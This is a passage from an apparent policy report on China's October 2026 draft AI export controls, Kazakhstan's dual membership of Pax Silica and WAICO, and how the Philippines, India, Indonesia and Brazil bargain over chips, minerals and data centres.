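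MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology published the proposal on 16 October in MOFCOM's Announcement No. 48 (2026). The proposal would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

Across the three fields, the draft would prohibit 14 exports and restrict 26. A company can apply for a licence to export a restricted technology but cannot export a prohibited one. According to Xinhua, the prohibited list includes AI that generates and mutates malicious code, while AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities would be restricted. Beijing was worried about some of the same abilities that had alarmed Washington in June.

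In *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains some of the tests other than size and performance. China classifies data by its importance to the state. A model trained on what it calls "core" data could not leave the country, and one trained on "important" data would need a licence, however small the model was. Agent technology above a certain level of performance would also need a licence, and China would prohibit its export if it was mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government systems.

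Under the draft, MOFCOM considers whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, so not every foreign use of a restricted model is controlled. The table shows how this test applies to a Chinese company with customers in Kenya.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, website or app | Exempt |
| Puts a lightweight version on customers' devices | Exempt |
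| Runs the model on its own cloud servers in Kenya | Export, but may qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a Kenyan ministry's servers | Export, so it needs a licence |
| Publishes the weights for the first time | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Leaves up weights that it has already published | Exempt |

An automatic licence is meant to take almost no time. MOFCOM's phrase, quoted by Xinhua, means roughly "export as soon as you declare". Chinese companies could also get one for building their own computing centres abroad, for joint research that uses foreign resources, and for having foreign factories make their chips. Chip designers need the last of these because they have to send their designs to the factory.

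MOFCOM also promises "more convenience and support" for technology exports between WAICO members when the exports are for training, technology sharing or joint rule-making. Kenya signed the WAICO agreement and Ghana did not, so a Kenyan ministry might get a restricted model more easily than a Ghanaian one. This would be one of the first concrete advantages of membership, but MOFCOM has not explained what the support would include, or whether a state that has signed but not ratified the agreement would count as a member.

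### A model far below the threshold that still needs a licence

The draft uses three main measures to decide whether a model is advanced enough to restrict: training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and ability that ranks in the world's top ten. Yuyuan Tantian lists them side by side, and the example here assumes that meeting any one is enough.

Most large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and these are the active parameters. In training, the computer performs about two operations per active parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust that parameter. This gives a common rule of thumb:

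training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 40 billion × 30 trillion, or 7.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. The threshold is about 14 times higher, so the same model would need some 417 trillion tokens to reach it.

If the model has 1 trillion parameters in total, it is also well below the size limit, but it still needs a licence if it ranks eighth in the world. This case is realistic, because the best Chinese open models would probably have met the ranking test on the index that Mozilla used in September.

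A ranking is hard to use in a legal rule because it depends on who tests the models and when. A model could be ninth when its developer applies for a licence and fourteenth two months later, after competitors have released new ones. A developer can stay under the size limit by building a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, but to avoid the ranking test it would have to build a less capable model. MOFCOM has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, but for AI it would need to do this every few months.

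Some models already exceed the limit of 2 trillion parameters, the figure that leads Caixin's report *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, according to Science and Technology Daily. Moonshot published its weights on 27 July, as *如何炼成全球参数最大开源模型* (2026) reported in the overseas edition of People's Daily, so the exemption for public technology covers it. A successor of the same size would not have that exemption. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max has 2.4 trillion parameters and DeepSeek's V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, according to *从1.6万亿到5万亿*, a self-published post on a Chinese investment site.

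The compute threshold probably matters less for now, since Chinese developers are short of the chips for such a large training run. Washington used the same figure of 10<sup>26</sup> in the January 2025 rule that the Trump administration later dropped. That rule covered only models whose weights had not been published.

### DeepSeek and MiniMax register

The licence requirement was only a proposal in October, but a duty to register exports took effect the same day. A Chinese company must register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology to a foreigner or licenses it for use abroad. It must also register if a foreign owner takes control of the company that holds the technology, which addresses the earlier worry about start-ups. The duty also covers exports already under way.

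The company has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. It then reports the exporter, recipient, destination, purpose and expected value. These details are simple enough to give for a contract with a hospital in Nairobi, but it is less clear whom a developer should name as the recipient of a file that anyone can download.

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, seem to have cleared China's export controls. On 22 October the account Yuyuan Tantian announced that both had registered and had then released models openly and licensed them abroad. Stan (2026), *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes the account as saying that companies could carry on commercialising "as usual". *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) points out that foreigners were already using DeepSeek's models, so the registration did not open a new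 market.

It shows that, within a week of the announcement, the new paperwork had not stopped two important companies. But companies register an export only to notify the government, whereas a licence requirement lets the government refuse it. Yuyuan Tantian did not name the models either, so the announcement does not show that the ministry had cleared one above the thresholds. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the draft told Yuyuan Tantian that companies now mainly wanted clearer instructions.

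The consultation closed on 15 November, but the draft is not yet law. The two ministries still have to issue a final catalogue, and companies must keep registering their exports until it takes effect. The final version could change the thresholds or the conditions for automatic licences, so foreign users cannot yet rely on the October terms.

### Who decides, and what a foreign user can lose

| | American order, June 2026 | Chinese draft, October 2026 |
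|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary, by letter to one company | MOFCOM and the science ministry, through a published catalogue |
| What brings a model under control | Officials' concern about a named model | Size, compute, rank, training data or sensitive use |
| Notice | None | A month for comments, but registration from the first day |
| Use through an API | Blocked without a licence | Exempt |
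| Copies already downloaded | None, because Anthropic keeps its weights | Keep working |

China's draft is more predictable on paper. A developer can look up most of the thresholds before it starts training, whereas Anthropic could not have found the June restriction in any published rule. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear", according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Foreign governments would also benefit from such a process. Axios reported that Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, told a panel the American industry was "frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy.

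Officials still have discretion over how they use a threshold after it is published. The Chinese ministries can refuse an ordinary licence, and MOFCOM can require registration in situations it has not yet listed. The American system at least let a customer sue the government within 11 days, but 18 days without a model is a long time for a hospital that depends on it.

Yuyuan Tantian argues that China regulates the act of exporting and applies objective standards to everyone, while the United States treats countries differently depending on their camp. American chip policy often does this, but the June order shut out allies and rivals alike. China's own draft would favour members of WAICO, whose Council can reject applicants.

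For foreign users, the most important difference is whether they can keep a model they already have. A hospital that used Fable lost access in June, with no time to move its work elsewhere. Chinese restrictions would not take away downloaded copies of Kimi K3, but Moonshot's next model might arrive late or only through an API.

The Chinese draft therefore restricts API access least, although this kind of access gives foreign users the least control. A foreign customer could use DeepSeek's API without an export licence but could still lose access. A ministry that wanted to avoid that risk by running a restricted Chinese model on its own servers would have to wait for a licence.

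### Is China's open offer closing?

Before the draft came out, Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* advised readers to stop assuming that every future Chinese model would be open, but doubted that open models were about to disappear. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) saw Beijing moving towards three tiers, with basic models released freely, frontier models subject to a security review, and the most sensitive models kept inside China.

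The October draft is structured in much the same way. Most technology can be exported freely, advanced models need a licence, and some technology cannot be exported at all. The automatic licence makes it easier to publish a restricted model but does not help with a prohibited one. A lot will depend on where officials draw the line between the two for general-purpose models. A model that is very good at programming can probably also write malicious code, and if MOFCOM prohibited whole models because of this ability, the best Chinese models could not be published.

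There is still some reason to believe MOFCOM's assurances. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the ministry's statement that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable, and the draft is milder than the limits on foreign downloads discussed over the summer. Beijing also has its own reasons to keep weights open. Cheung and Wang describe open models as a way to make up for China's shortage of computing power and to help its chipmakers, and those benefits would shrink if developers stopped publishing them.

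Until now, a Chinese developer could decide for itself whether to publish a frontier model. Under the draft, it would also need the state's permission, even if the state almost always gave it. Beijing could later slow down the automatic licence, or refuse it for certain models, without building a new system, much as it moved from licensing gallium exports to banning sales to the United States. It is harder to withhold published weights from one country, since anyone can copy them, so in a serious dispute Beijing might have to choose between keeping a model open to everyone and closing it to everyone, including the partners it has been trying to win.

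## Kazakhstan's double membership and the draft US letter

Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both sides. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June 2026 and the WAICO agreement three weeks later. In August, Reuters reported that the State Department had drafted a letter telling its partners they could not belong to both. The department had not sent the letter by 9 November, and Kazakhstan was still in both groups.

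### What Kazakhstan sells and what it needs

Kazakhstan's main contribution to the AI stack is fuel for power stations. It mined about 40% of the world's uranium in 2025 and supplied 28% of the uranium that American reactor operators received, second only to Canada, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Its Ulba plant makes nuclear fuel pellets, along with beryllium, tantalum and niobium products. The country also produces copper, titanium, aluminium and zinc.

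Gallium and tungsten would do more to reduce dependence on China, but Kazakhstan's projects for both are still at the planning stage. The mining company Eurasian Resources Group plans to produce 15 tonnes of gallium a year, equal to about 60% of American gallium imports in 2025. Much of it may go to Japan, because Mitsubishi has a long-term supply agreement. An American-backed project would mine and refine tungsten.

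Kazakhstan depends on both of its large neighbours for trade, so offending either would be risky. China supplies 32.2% of its imports and Russia 27%, according to the Atlas Institute's *A Message to Europe*. Oil makes up about half of Kazakhstan's exports, according to Assel Bitabar's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI. Most of that oil reaches the sea through a pipeline across Russia. Some goods can avoid Russia by taking the Middle Corridor, a trade route across the Caspian Sea to Europe. The government hedges by working with all sides, a policy it calls "multi-vector".

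Kazakhstan mainly wants chips from the United States. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia's H200, and the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. In June the AI ministry and the telecoms company Kazakhtelecom signed framework agreements with Firebird, an American data-centre developer, for a site at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining and power-generating city. The AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, says the site will run 100,000 graphics processors, nearly three times the number of chips Washington authorised for G42 or Humain in 2025. The planned cost is $10 billion. Construction has begun, and Madiyev plans to have 186 megawatts running in 2027. But in October, the companies were still signing an initial agreement to build a data centre.

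Pax Silica does not guarantee any of these chips. Madiyev hoped joining would bring investment, technology and more mineral processing to Kazakhstan. "We aim to move beyond the role of a raw materials supplier," he said in *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (Government of Kazakhstan, 2026).

China also supplies some of Kazakhstan's AI. The Chinese company 01.AI was a partner in AlemLLM, a national language model. WAICO also gives Kazakhstan a vote on common rules. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the Shanghai conference in July that no country should remain "only a consumer" of AI. He spoke second, ahead of the UN secretary-general. Tokayev has also proposed Astana as WAICO's regional centre, according to ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*. Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan also signed the agreement,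 so if Kazakhstan had stayed out, it would have had no say in a body that most of its Central Asian neighbours had joined.

WAICO seems to ask for little in return. The Times of Central Asia found that Kazakhstan's published summary of the agreement mentions no commitments on data sharing, access to computing power, procurement or controlled technology.

### Helberg's "purity test"

At the Hudson Institute on 29 January, the moderator asked Jacob Helberg about partners that had been happy to deal with both American and Chinese suppliers. He replied that many countries had done business that was politically acceptable at the time, and that Washington would "quickly run out of friends" if it applied a "purity test".

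Helberg was excusing only what countries had done in the past, and he added that partners would have to meet "pretty strict standards" from now on. *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026) overstates his remark by presenting it as a sign that members could go on working with China.

Helberg was more generous when a Nikkei Asia journalist asked whether Kazakhstan and other mineral-rich countries with good relations with China were too much "on the fence" to join. He said they probably were not. China had been willing to recruit American allies such as Italy to its Belt and Road Initiative, he said, so the United States had to "meet people where they are". He also said minerals were "just not that sensitive" compared with semiconductor manufacturing. Italy's later choices support his approach. It left the Belt and Road Initiative and, according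 to MLex's *US welcomes Italy into Pax Silica supply chain initiative* (2026), had joined the American coalition by early August.

### The draft letter

The August draft was much stricter. State Department officials addressed it to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, according to the Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. They wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and urged governments to "choose deliberately". They added that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that a country could not combine with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own".

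The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters anonymously that it was difficult to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one system while joining a Chinese initiative with a competing vision.

The draft was undated, and Reuters could not find out when officials planned to send it or whether they might change it first. The State Department would not comment on "purportedly leaked internal documents". China's embassy in Washington said politicising trade and technology would "only stifle global AI advances", and Kazakhstan's embassy did not respond.

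Some of the 35 governments, such as Lithuania's, had signed only the AI Opportunity Statement, so they had no Pax Silica membership to lose. For them, and for every Pax Silica member except Kazakhstan, the letter would mainly be a warning not to join WAICO later. The letter's wording also allows for a compromise. The WAICO agreement does not require members to buy Chinese technology or stay out of American groups, so Washington could decide that the two sets of expectations do not conflict.

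### Pressure in private and no public answer

American officials may already have made the demand in person. *Pax Silica или WAICO* (2026), an article by Azattyq Asia, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's Russian-language service for Central Asia, cites a local news site's report that Paul Kapur, the assistant secretary of state for the region, raised the issue in Astana. He reportedly called the two initiatives "mutually exclusive".

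The report dates his visit to late August. But the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan and the United States Discussed Prospects* (2026) describes a meeting with Kapur in Astana on 12 August, two days before the leak. Either he went twice or one account has the wrong date. The government's account covers energy, minerals and technology but not WAICO. WAICO may still have come up, since governments often leave disagreements out of such summaries.

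Kazakhstan has not publicly answered the draft letter, but it has kept working with China. On 18 August the two countries' academies of sciences agreed to build an AI platform for research, according to Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). In an interview with Xinhua around the start of September, Tokayev said Kazakhstan's views on fair access to technology were close to China's and called WAICO a significant step.

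Uzbekistan, which belongs to WAICO but not Pax Silica, has been more open about what it wants. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to its president, praised American chips and models for their quality and Chinese models for their price, and said "we would like to have access to both."

The letter had still not been sent in early November, according to Allen Alekeyev's opinion article *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (2026). He thinks Kazakhstan is trying to give each power a different role, offering Washington a place to promote its voluntary safety rules and Beijing an active member for its new organization.

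There is no public sign that the State Department has withdrawn or softened the demand. The US-China talks on AI that autumn gave it a reason to avoid a public quarrel over WAICO, but neither government has linked the two. Trump had also invited Tokayev to the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would have made it awkward to threaten him.

Of Pax Silica's 26 member countries in early December, only Kazakhstan is among WAICO's 37 named founders. China has not named the 38th founder, so a second country could belong to both groups, though this is unlikely. No state is known to have left either group.

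### What each side could lose

Washington's threat to expel Kazakhstan can work only if Kazakhstan would lose more by leaving Pax Silica than by leaving WAICO. Otherwise, it will choose China. Expelling Kazakhstan must also harm the United States less than tolerating its double membership, or Kazakhstan can assume that Washington is bluffing.

Membership of Pax Silica isn't worth much by itself. Bean found few tangible results and warned that the coalition would suffer if its partners saw no clear benefits. If expelled, Kazakhstan would lose some shared investment opportunities and a vague promise of access to technology. WAICO membership may not be worth much more, since it brings a vote and perhaps some training places and easier licences for Chinese technology.

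But leaving WAICO under American pressure would publicly insult China, which supplies almost a third of Kazakhstan's imports. Leaving would therefore harm Kazakhstan much more than staying out would have. Wilder Alejandro Sánchez, a Washington consultant who follows the region, told Azattyq Asia that the pressure could easily backfire. He did not think joining both groups was a mistake, but said Astana had failed to anticipate Washington's objection.

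The United States could make the threat much stronger by tying membership to chip licences, though that would also raise its own costs.

| What Washington withdraws | What Kazakhstan loses | What the United States risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica membership | Shared investment projects and a vague promise of access | Influence over new mineral projects, and other members' trust |
| Membership and chip licences | The Nvidia processors planned for Ekibastuz | Large chip sales, and Chinese suppliers taking over the site |

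Neither option would stop China from buying Kazakh minerals. According to Reuters, the United States hopes that making countries choose will deprive China of resources, but expelling Kazakhstan would give it more reason to sell to China. The United States would probably keep getting Kazakh uranium, because the mining companies would still want American customers. But it could lose influence over who buys gallium or tungsten from future projects. Because those projects are not yet producing, Washington might not notice that loss for years.

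Washington might still expel Kazakhstan to deter other members from joining WAICO. That could be worth losing one mineral supplier if it kept several members out, but no other member is publicly preparing to join. An expulsion would also show the remaining members that Washington could remove them, even though the declaration contains no procedure for removing members.

Kazakhstan might be able to avoid openly choosing between the blocs by delaying ratification of the WAICO agreement without formally leaving, but the delay would weaken its case for hosting the regional centre.

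### Should members have to choose?

The strongest reason to demand exclusive membership is the risk that technology will leak. Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that selling technology abroad always loses some advantage, because more people have it. A country that helps write common standards with China might adopt Chinese equipment in the same networks as American systems, which could let Chinese companies learn about the American systems. The Times of Central Asia points out that the risk is greater for data centres and advanced technology than for mining. Helberg's relaxed view of minerals therefore doesn't settle what to do about Ekibastuz.

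However, WAICO membership doesn't reliably predict where chips are diverted. Singapore has never joined, but in November BIS blacklisted three companies there over the risk of chip diversion. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies also applies regardless of which groups the host country belongs to. Kazakhstan has tightened its own controls on dual-use goods and tracks their movement electronically, which would make such rules easier to enforce.

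Supporters of exclusivity can also point to free riding. If Japan pays extra for equipment and minerals from outside China, it may resent a member that attracts Pax Silica investment while buying the cheaper Chinese versions. This is a small problem for now because the declaration does not require anyone to pay more, but it would become serious if members agreed on a price floor for minerals. Even then, a common tariff would address it more directly than a ban on joining WAICO, because a country can buy cheap Chinese metal without belonging to any Chinese organization.

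Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, supports Pax Silica but doubts that Washington should use it to make countries choose. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), he argues that many governments already worry about depending too much on the United States, that AI's future is very uncertain, and that Trump's policies "might not have staying power".

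This is a good argument for a country in Kazakhstan's position, since a data centre at Ekibastuz could easily outlast several American policies. Wong and colleagues cite the June order against Anthropic when they advise Southeast Asian governments to resist the same demand. Bremmer also questions whether AI is a zero-sum contest and calls for more global coordination. That is a weaker objection to exclusive membership, because Washington and Beijing could still negotiate even if every other country had picked a side.

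Discussing sensitive technology in a smaller group without Kazakhstan would be milder than expelling it. The ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration in November proposed such a group. Germany and the Netherlands are not in it either, so officials probably did not design it with Kazakhstan in mind. But it would let the United States work with Kazakhstan on minerals while keeping it out of the most sensitive discussions, which is close to the distinction Helberg made in January.

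## How the Philippines, India, Indonesia and Brazil bargain

Like Kazakhstan, many larger countries want something from both the United States and China. The Philippines and India joined Pax Silica in 2026, while Indonesia and Brazil helped found WAICO, but all four still do business with the other side. Each has something that Washington or Beijing wants, and they have used it to bargain for factories, computing power or better terms, some much more successfully than others.

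### The Philippines: a site without a contract

The Philippines joined Pax Silica on 16 April 2026. The same day, the State Department announced plans for an economic security zone of 16.2 square kilometres (4,000 acres) at New Clark City, north of Manila, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*. It would be the coalition's first physical site, where companies would package chips, process minerals and make electronic parts.

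The Philippines already exports about $50 billion of chips and components a year, mostly from the cheaper end of the industry. According to Pacific Forum's *The Pilot*, 73% of its semiconductor manufacturing services specialise in assembly, testing and packaging. The country also has nickel, cobalt and copper, and is close to the chip factories of Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The Lowy Institute's *The Philippines has a golden chance to get Pax Silica right* adds that Chinese capital and technology are less entrenched there than in most of Southeast Asia, so Philippine manufacturers can more credibly assure American defence buyers that their products don't depend on China.

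The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state agency that redevelops former military land, would lease out the site and charge no rent for the first two years. Its chief executive, Joshua Bingcang, told a Senate hearing on 14 August that the government would provide only the land. Investors would pay for the factories and put money into power and water, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Pax Silica plans still unclear as BCDA admits lack of local consultation* (2026).

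The zone's legal status has been more controversial. In April the Wall Street Journal described the zone as a US-administered hub on Philippine soil, according to RANE's *Washington and Manila to Launch Strategic Manufacturing Push in Luzon* (2026). Other reports said American staff would have diplomatic immunity. "That's their request but we did not agree to that," Bingcang said in May, according to The Next Web's *The US is building a 4,000-acre AI hub in the Philippines*. Officials also denied that American law would apply there, according to The Straits Times' *Philippines rejects special US status for planned Luzon industrial hub* (2026).

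Economists call the problem behind such requests the obsolescing bargain. Before a company builds a plant, it can threaten to go elsewhere, so the host country makes concessions. Once the company has spent billions on something it can't move, the host can raise the rent or change the rules. Investors therefore want guarantees at the start. Helberg said at the site in May that investments had to "outlive administrations in both of our countries", and a Philippine president serves only one six-year term. Manila could meet much of this concern with a long lease and international arbitration, without giving up jurisdiction.

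Jurisdiction is especially sensitive at Clark, which was a huge American air base until 1991, the year the Philippine Senate rejected a new bases treaty. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Proposed US-led tech hub in the Philippines will secure supply chains* (2026) saw the hub as a symbolic American return.

Most of the investors are still prospects. In July the finance secretary named the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn as the planned anchor, according to Interaksyon's *Philippines eyes Pax Silica framework deal with US within this year* (2026), but in August the Senate heard that investors had not submitted a development plan. By late September BCDA had a wish list that included Apple, Nvidia and TSMC, and planned to approach them after signing an agreement with Washington, according to Hilotin's *Apple, Nvidia, TSMC on Philippines wish list*. BCDA was also talking to at least three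 other countries about New Clark City.

Job estimates vary widely. *Pax Silica in New Clark City Could Create 300,000 Jobs for Filipinos* (Oliquino, 2026) reports that the Philippine ambassador to Washington spoke of up to 300,000 jobs by 2027. That date is not credible, because officials were aiming to break ground before the end of 2028. The figures given at the August hearing were about 200,000 direct jobs and $70 billion of investment over ten years. BCDA expects up to 190,000 jobs and 180 billion pesos of government income over the project's lifetime, and says full development could take 30 years. Government income would average 6 billion pesos (roughly $100 million) a year over that period, so most of the benefit would have to come from wages and orders for local suppliers.

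Philippine suppliers gained little from earlier export factories. In *Pax Silica and the Philippine Industrial Upgrading Challenge* (2026), Balaoing-Pelkmans, an economist at the University of the Philippines, warns that New Clark City could become an enclave where foreign companies design, own and run everything. Support programmes have been scattered across agencies and often stopped when priorities changed, and most training is still for lower-skilled work. She sees better prospects in engineering services, industrial software and AI-enabled business services than in chip fabrication alone.

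BCDA's initial survey found about 40 structures housing some 200 Aeta, an Indigenous people, on 10 hectares of the site (Ayeng 2026, *Philippines Awaits US Response on Pax Silica Deal for High-Tech Industrial Hub*). Those 10 hectares are less than 1% of the zone, so the number may grow. The government has promised relocation sites and financial help, but in August it had not finished consulting the affected communities.

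President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. answered environmental objections by ruling out data centres at the site, as Ayeng (2026) reported in *Marcos Defends Pax Silica Initiative Amid Protests Over Tarlac AI Hub*. This solves only part of the problem, because chip factories need very pure water and produce contaminated wastewater, according to *Pax Silica and the Cost of "Progress"* (2026), a policy brief from the environmental group CEC Philippines. Without data centres, the zone itself would also add little to the country's computing power.

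By 4 November the Philippines was waiting for Washington to reply to a draft framework agreement. President Trump visited Manila two weeks later, but the two governments did not sign it. About 6,000 people joined protests around the visit, and police detained at least 245, according to Human Rights Watch figures in Docot (2026), *Marcos*. On 20 November Marcos said the protesters could not be objecting to specific provisions because none existed, but his spokeswoman had described a draft. Opponents had asked the government to publish any terms on territory, jurisdiction, regulatory exemptions, tax and security, as Rosete (2026) reported in *'Make Pax Silica deal public'*.

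Trade officials still hoped to sign the deal by the end of the year. Smith (2026), in *Trump Left Manila Without a Pax Silica Deal*, argues that Manila should use the time to publish the draft and settle which companies will hire and who will pay for training. The delay may also help Manila because Washington has promoted New Clark City as the model for other sites and so needs a deal too.

### India: a market too large to leave out

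India has about 1.4 billion people and roughly a fifth of the world's chip designers. Washington left it out of the Pax Silica launch in December 2025, invited it in January and sent Helberg to New Delhi for the signing in February. India gave up nothing visible in return. It remains in BRICS with China and Russia, and chairs the group in 2026. Washington and Beijing both endorsed a declaration from the summit where India signed.

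There is no public sign that the United States has asked India to leave BRICS, although the group has an AI centre in Shanghai. Kazakhstan has come under pressure for a similar overlap. BRICS is much broader than WAICO, which explains some of the difference, but India would also be far harder to replace.

India mainly wants to manufacture chips as well as design them. At the signing, the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said Indian engineers were already designing two-nanometre chips and that the industry would need about a million more skilled people, according to Entrepreneur India's *AI Summit 2026* (2026). The government pays up to half the cost of approved chip plants. Tata is building the first large commercial one with the Taiwanese company PSMC, but it will make older types of chip.

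India also has the world's third-largest rare-earth reserves but makes hardly any magnets, and Chinese export controls disrupted its carmakers in 2025. That November, India approved a subsidy of 72.8 billion rupees (about $800 million) for plants to make 6,000 tonnes of magnets a year. Pax Silica could help it find equipment and customers, though the declaration contains no commitment to do so.

The United States offered a "concierge service" to help signatories buy American AI chips. The service may speed up orders, but it doesn't provide a licence or a discount. India had already made chips cheaper for its own developers through its public AI programme, the IndiaAI Mission. By late 2025 the programme had gathered about 38,000 processors, which it rented out for around 65 rupees (about 75 cents) an hour each. Commercially, an eight-chip server rents for $20 an hour, or $2.50 per chip.

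The Indian company Sarvam used the programme's chips to train models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, then published the weights in early 2026. The models are much smaller than the largest Chinese open models, but Sarvam built them for Indian languages. Most of the programme's chips still come from Nvidia, so India has gained more control over its models than over its hardware.

Pax Silica probably accounts for little of this. India paid for the computing programme itself, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon had announced data-centre investments worth tens of billions of dollars before India joined. The Indian market attracted those companies, and they would probably have invested without Pax Silica.

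### Indonesia: refineries at home, mostly in Chinese hands

Indonesia mines more than half of the world's nickel. In 2020 it banned exports of raw nickel ore, so companies that wanted the metal had to refine it there. Nickel goes mainly into stainless steel and batteries and has little direct use in AI hardware, but the ban is the example other mineral producers discuss most.

Chinese companies brought the money and the technology to process Indonesia's low-grade nickel ore. According to the Indonesian government, exports of nickel products rose from about $3 billion in 2017 to more than $30 billion in 2022. The European Union challenged Indonesia's ban on nickel ore exports at the World Trade Organization (WTO) and won in 2022. Indonesia then appealed to the WTO's top court, which had no judges, so the ruling never took effect.

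The ban was much less successful at giving Indonesians control of the industry. Chinese companies own about three quarters of the refining capacity, and long tax holidays have reduced the state's tax revenue. Coal-fired plants supply much of the electricity. The large increase in Indonesian supply also lowered world prices, which hurt foreign competitors but reduced Indonesia's own earnings per tonne.

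Washington has tried to get access to the minerals through trade talks. In July 2025 Trump agreed to a 19% tariff on Indonesian goods instead of the 32% he had threatened. Indonesia agreed to remove restrictions on exports of industrial commodities, including critical minerals, to the United States and to make it easier for companies to transfer personal data there. Indonesian officials said afterwards that the promise covered processed minerals and that the ore ban would stay. The two governments signed a full agreement on 19 February 2026. A day later the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs that had pushed Indonesia to negotiate.

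Indonesia joined BRICS in 2025 and WAICO in July 2026, but its largest AI projects use American chips. Wong and colleagues describe a 360-megawatt data-centre campus on Batam, an island near Singapore, where the Australian company Firmus plans to run 170,000 Nvidia processors from early 2027. Indonesia is supplying the land and power. Firmus is not an American company, so it would probably need a licence for new chips under the November rule, and Nvidia has reportedly halted server shipments to Indonesia. Washington could therefore delay a project run by a company from Australia, a founding member of Pax Silica.

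### Brazil: large reserves and very little output

Brazil has about 21 million tonnes of rare-earth reserves, second only to China, according to the US Geological Survey. Its best-known rare-earth mine, Serra Verde in the state of Goiás, began commercial production only in 2024. It sold its first output to China because hardly anyone else could separate the metals.

American lenders have started to change that. In 2025 the US government's development bank approved a $465 million loan to improve and expand the mine, and Serra Verde shortened its Chinese contracts to end in 2026. But the loan was for mining, so it did not give Brazil the refining stage. China remains Brazil's largest trading partner, and the Chinese company CMOC has mined niobium, a metal for strengthening steel, in Goiás since 2016.

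Minerals also came up in Brazil's tariff dispute with Washington. After Trump announced a 50% tariff on many Brazilian goods in July 2025, Brazil's finance minister suggested that minerals could be part of a deal. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva insisted that Brazil would decide how to use its minerals and wanted more of them processed at home.

Brazil would struggle to copy Indonesia's export ban. Buyers already depended on Indonesian nickel in 2020, whereas they could easily manage without Brazil's small output of rare earths. Indonesia also had Chinese refiners willing to bring their technology. China guards its rare-earth processing technology much more closely, so Brazil would probably need partners from Australia, Japan, Europe or the United States. A ban imposed before the refineries existed could stop the mines from opening.

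Brazil's 2024 national AI plan set aside 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over five years for a supercomputer, Portuguese-language models and public services. The announced investment in a planned TikTok data centre in the state of Ceará is much larger, at more than 200 billion reais. American policy could affect that project, because TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese and Brazil is one of the five countries where most buyers need a licence for advanced chips. The exception for software that recommends videos might cover some of the data centre's work, but probably not the training of large general-purpose models.

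Several Latin American countries, including Argentina and Chile, have joined Pax Silica (Silva 2026, *Argentina, Chile Join US AI-Minerals Bloc Aimed at China*). None of them is as big a market as Brazil, but investors who want minerals or clean electricity can now compare Brazil's terms with theirs.

### What gives a country leverage

| Country | Main strength | What it has signed | What had arrived by early December 2026 |
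|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines | Location, land and security ties | Pax Silica | A marked site and an unsigned draft |
| India | Market and engineers | Pax Silica | Public computing and open models, mostly its own work |
| Indonesia | Nickel, land for data centres | WAICO and a US trade agreement | Refineries, mostly Chinese-owned |
| Brazil | Rare earths, market and electricity | WAICO | An American loan for one mine |

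Minerals give a government leverage when buyers already depend on its output and someone is willing to build a refinery there. Indonesia met both conditions. The Philippines is also a large nickel producer, but it mostly exports ore. In 2025 its Congress dropped a proposed ban on raw mineral exports after miners warned that the country had too few plants to process the ore. The threat of a ban is also weaker when buyers can find another supplier, and a shared price floor could give them more options by making new mines elsewhere profitable.

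A large market gives a government more durable bargaining power, because nobody can create another market like India's. It also lets the government wait. If one American company refuses to store data in India, a competitor may agree in order to get the customers. A small country that made the same demand might lose both companies.

Location can attract investors but rarely makes a country irreplaceable. The Philippines is near Taiwan and important shipping routes, so Washington also values its location for military reasons. The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests that Manila could use its new place in the supply chain to get stronger defence commitments. Those commitments might be worth more to the government than the factories, but they would not help the Aeta or a local supplier. They could also make Manila reluctant to press Washington on commercial terms.

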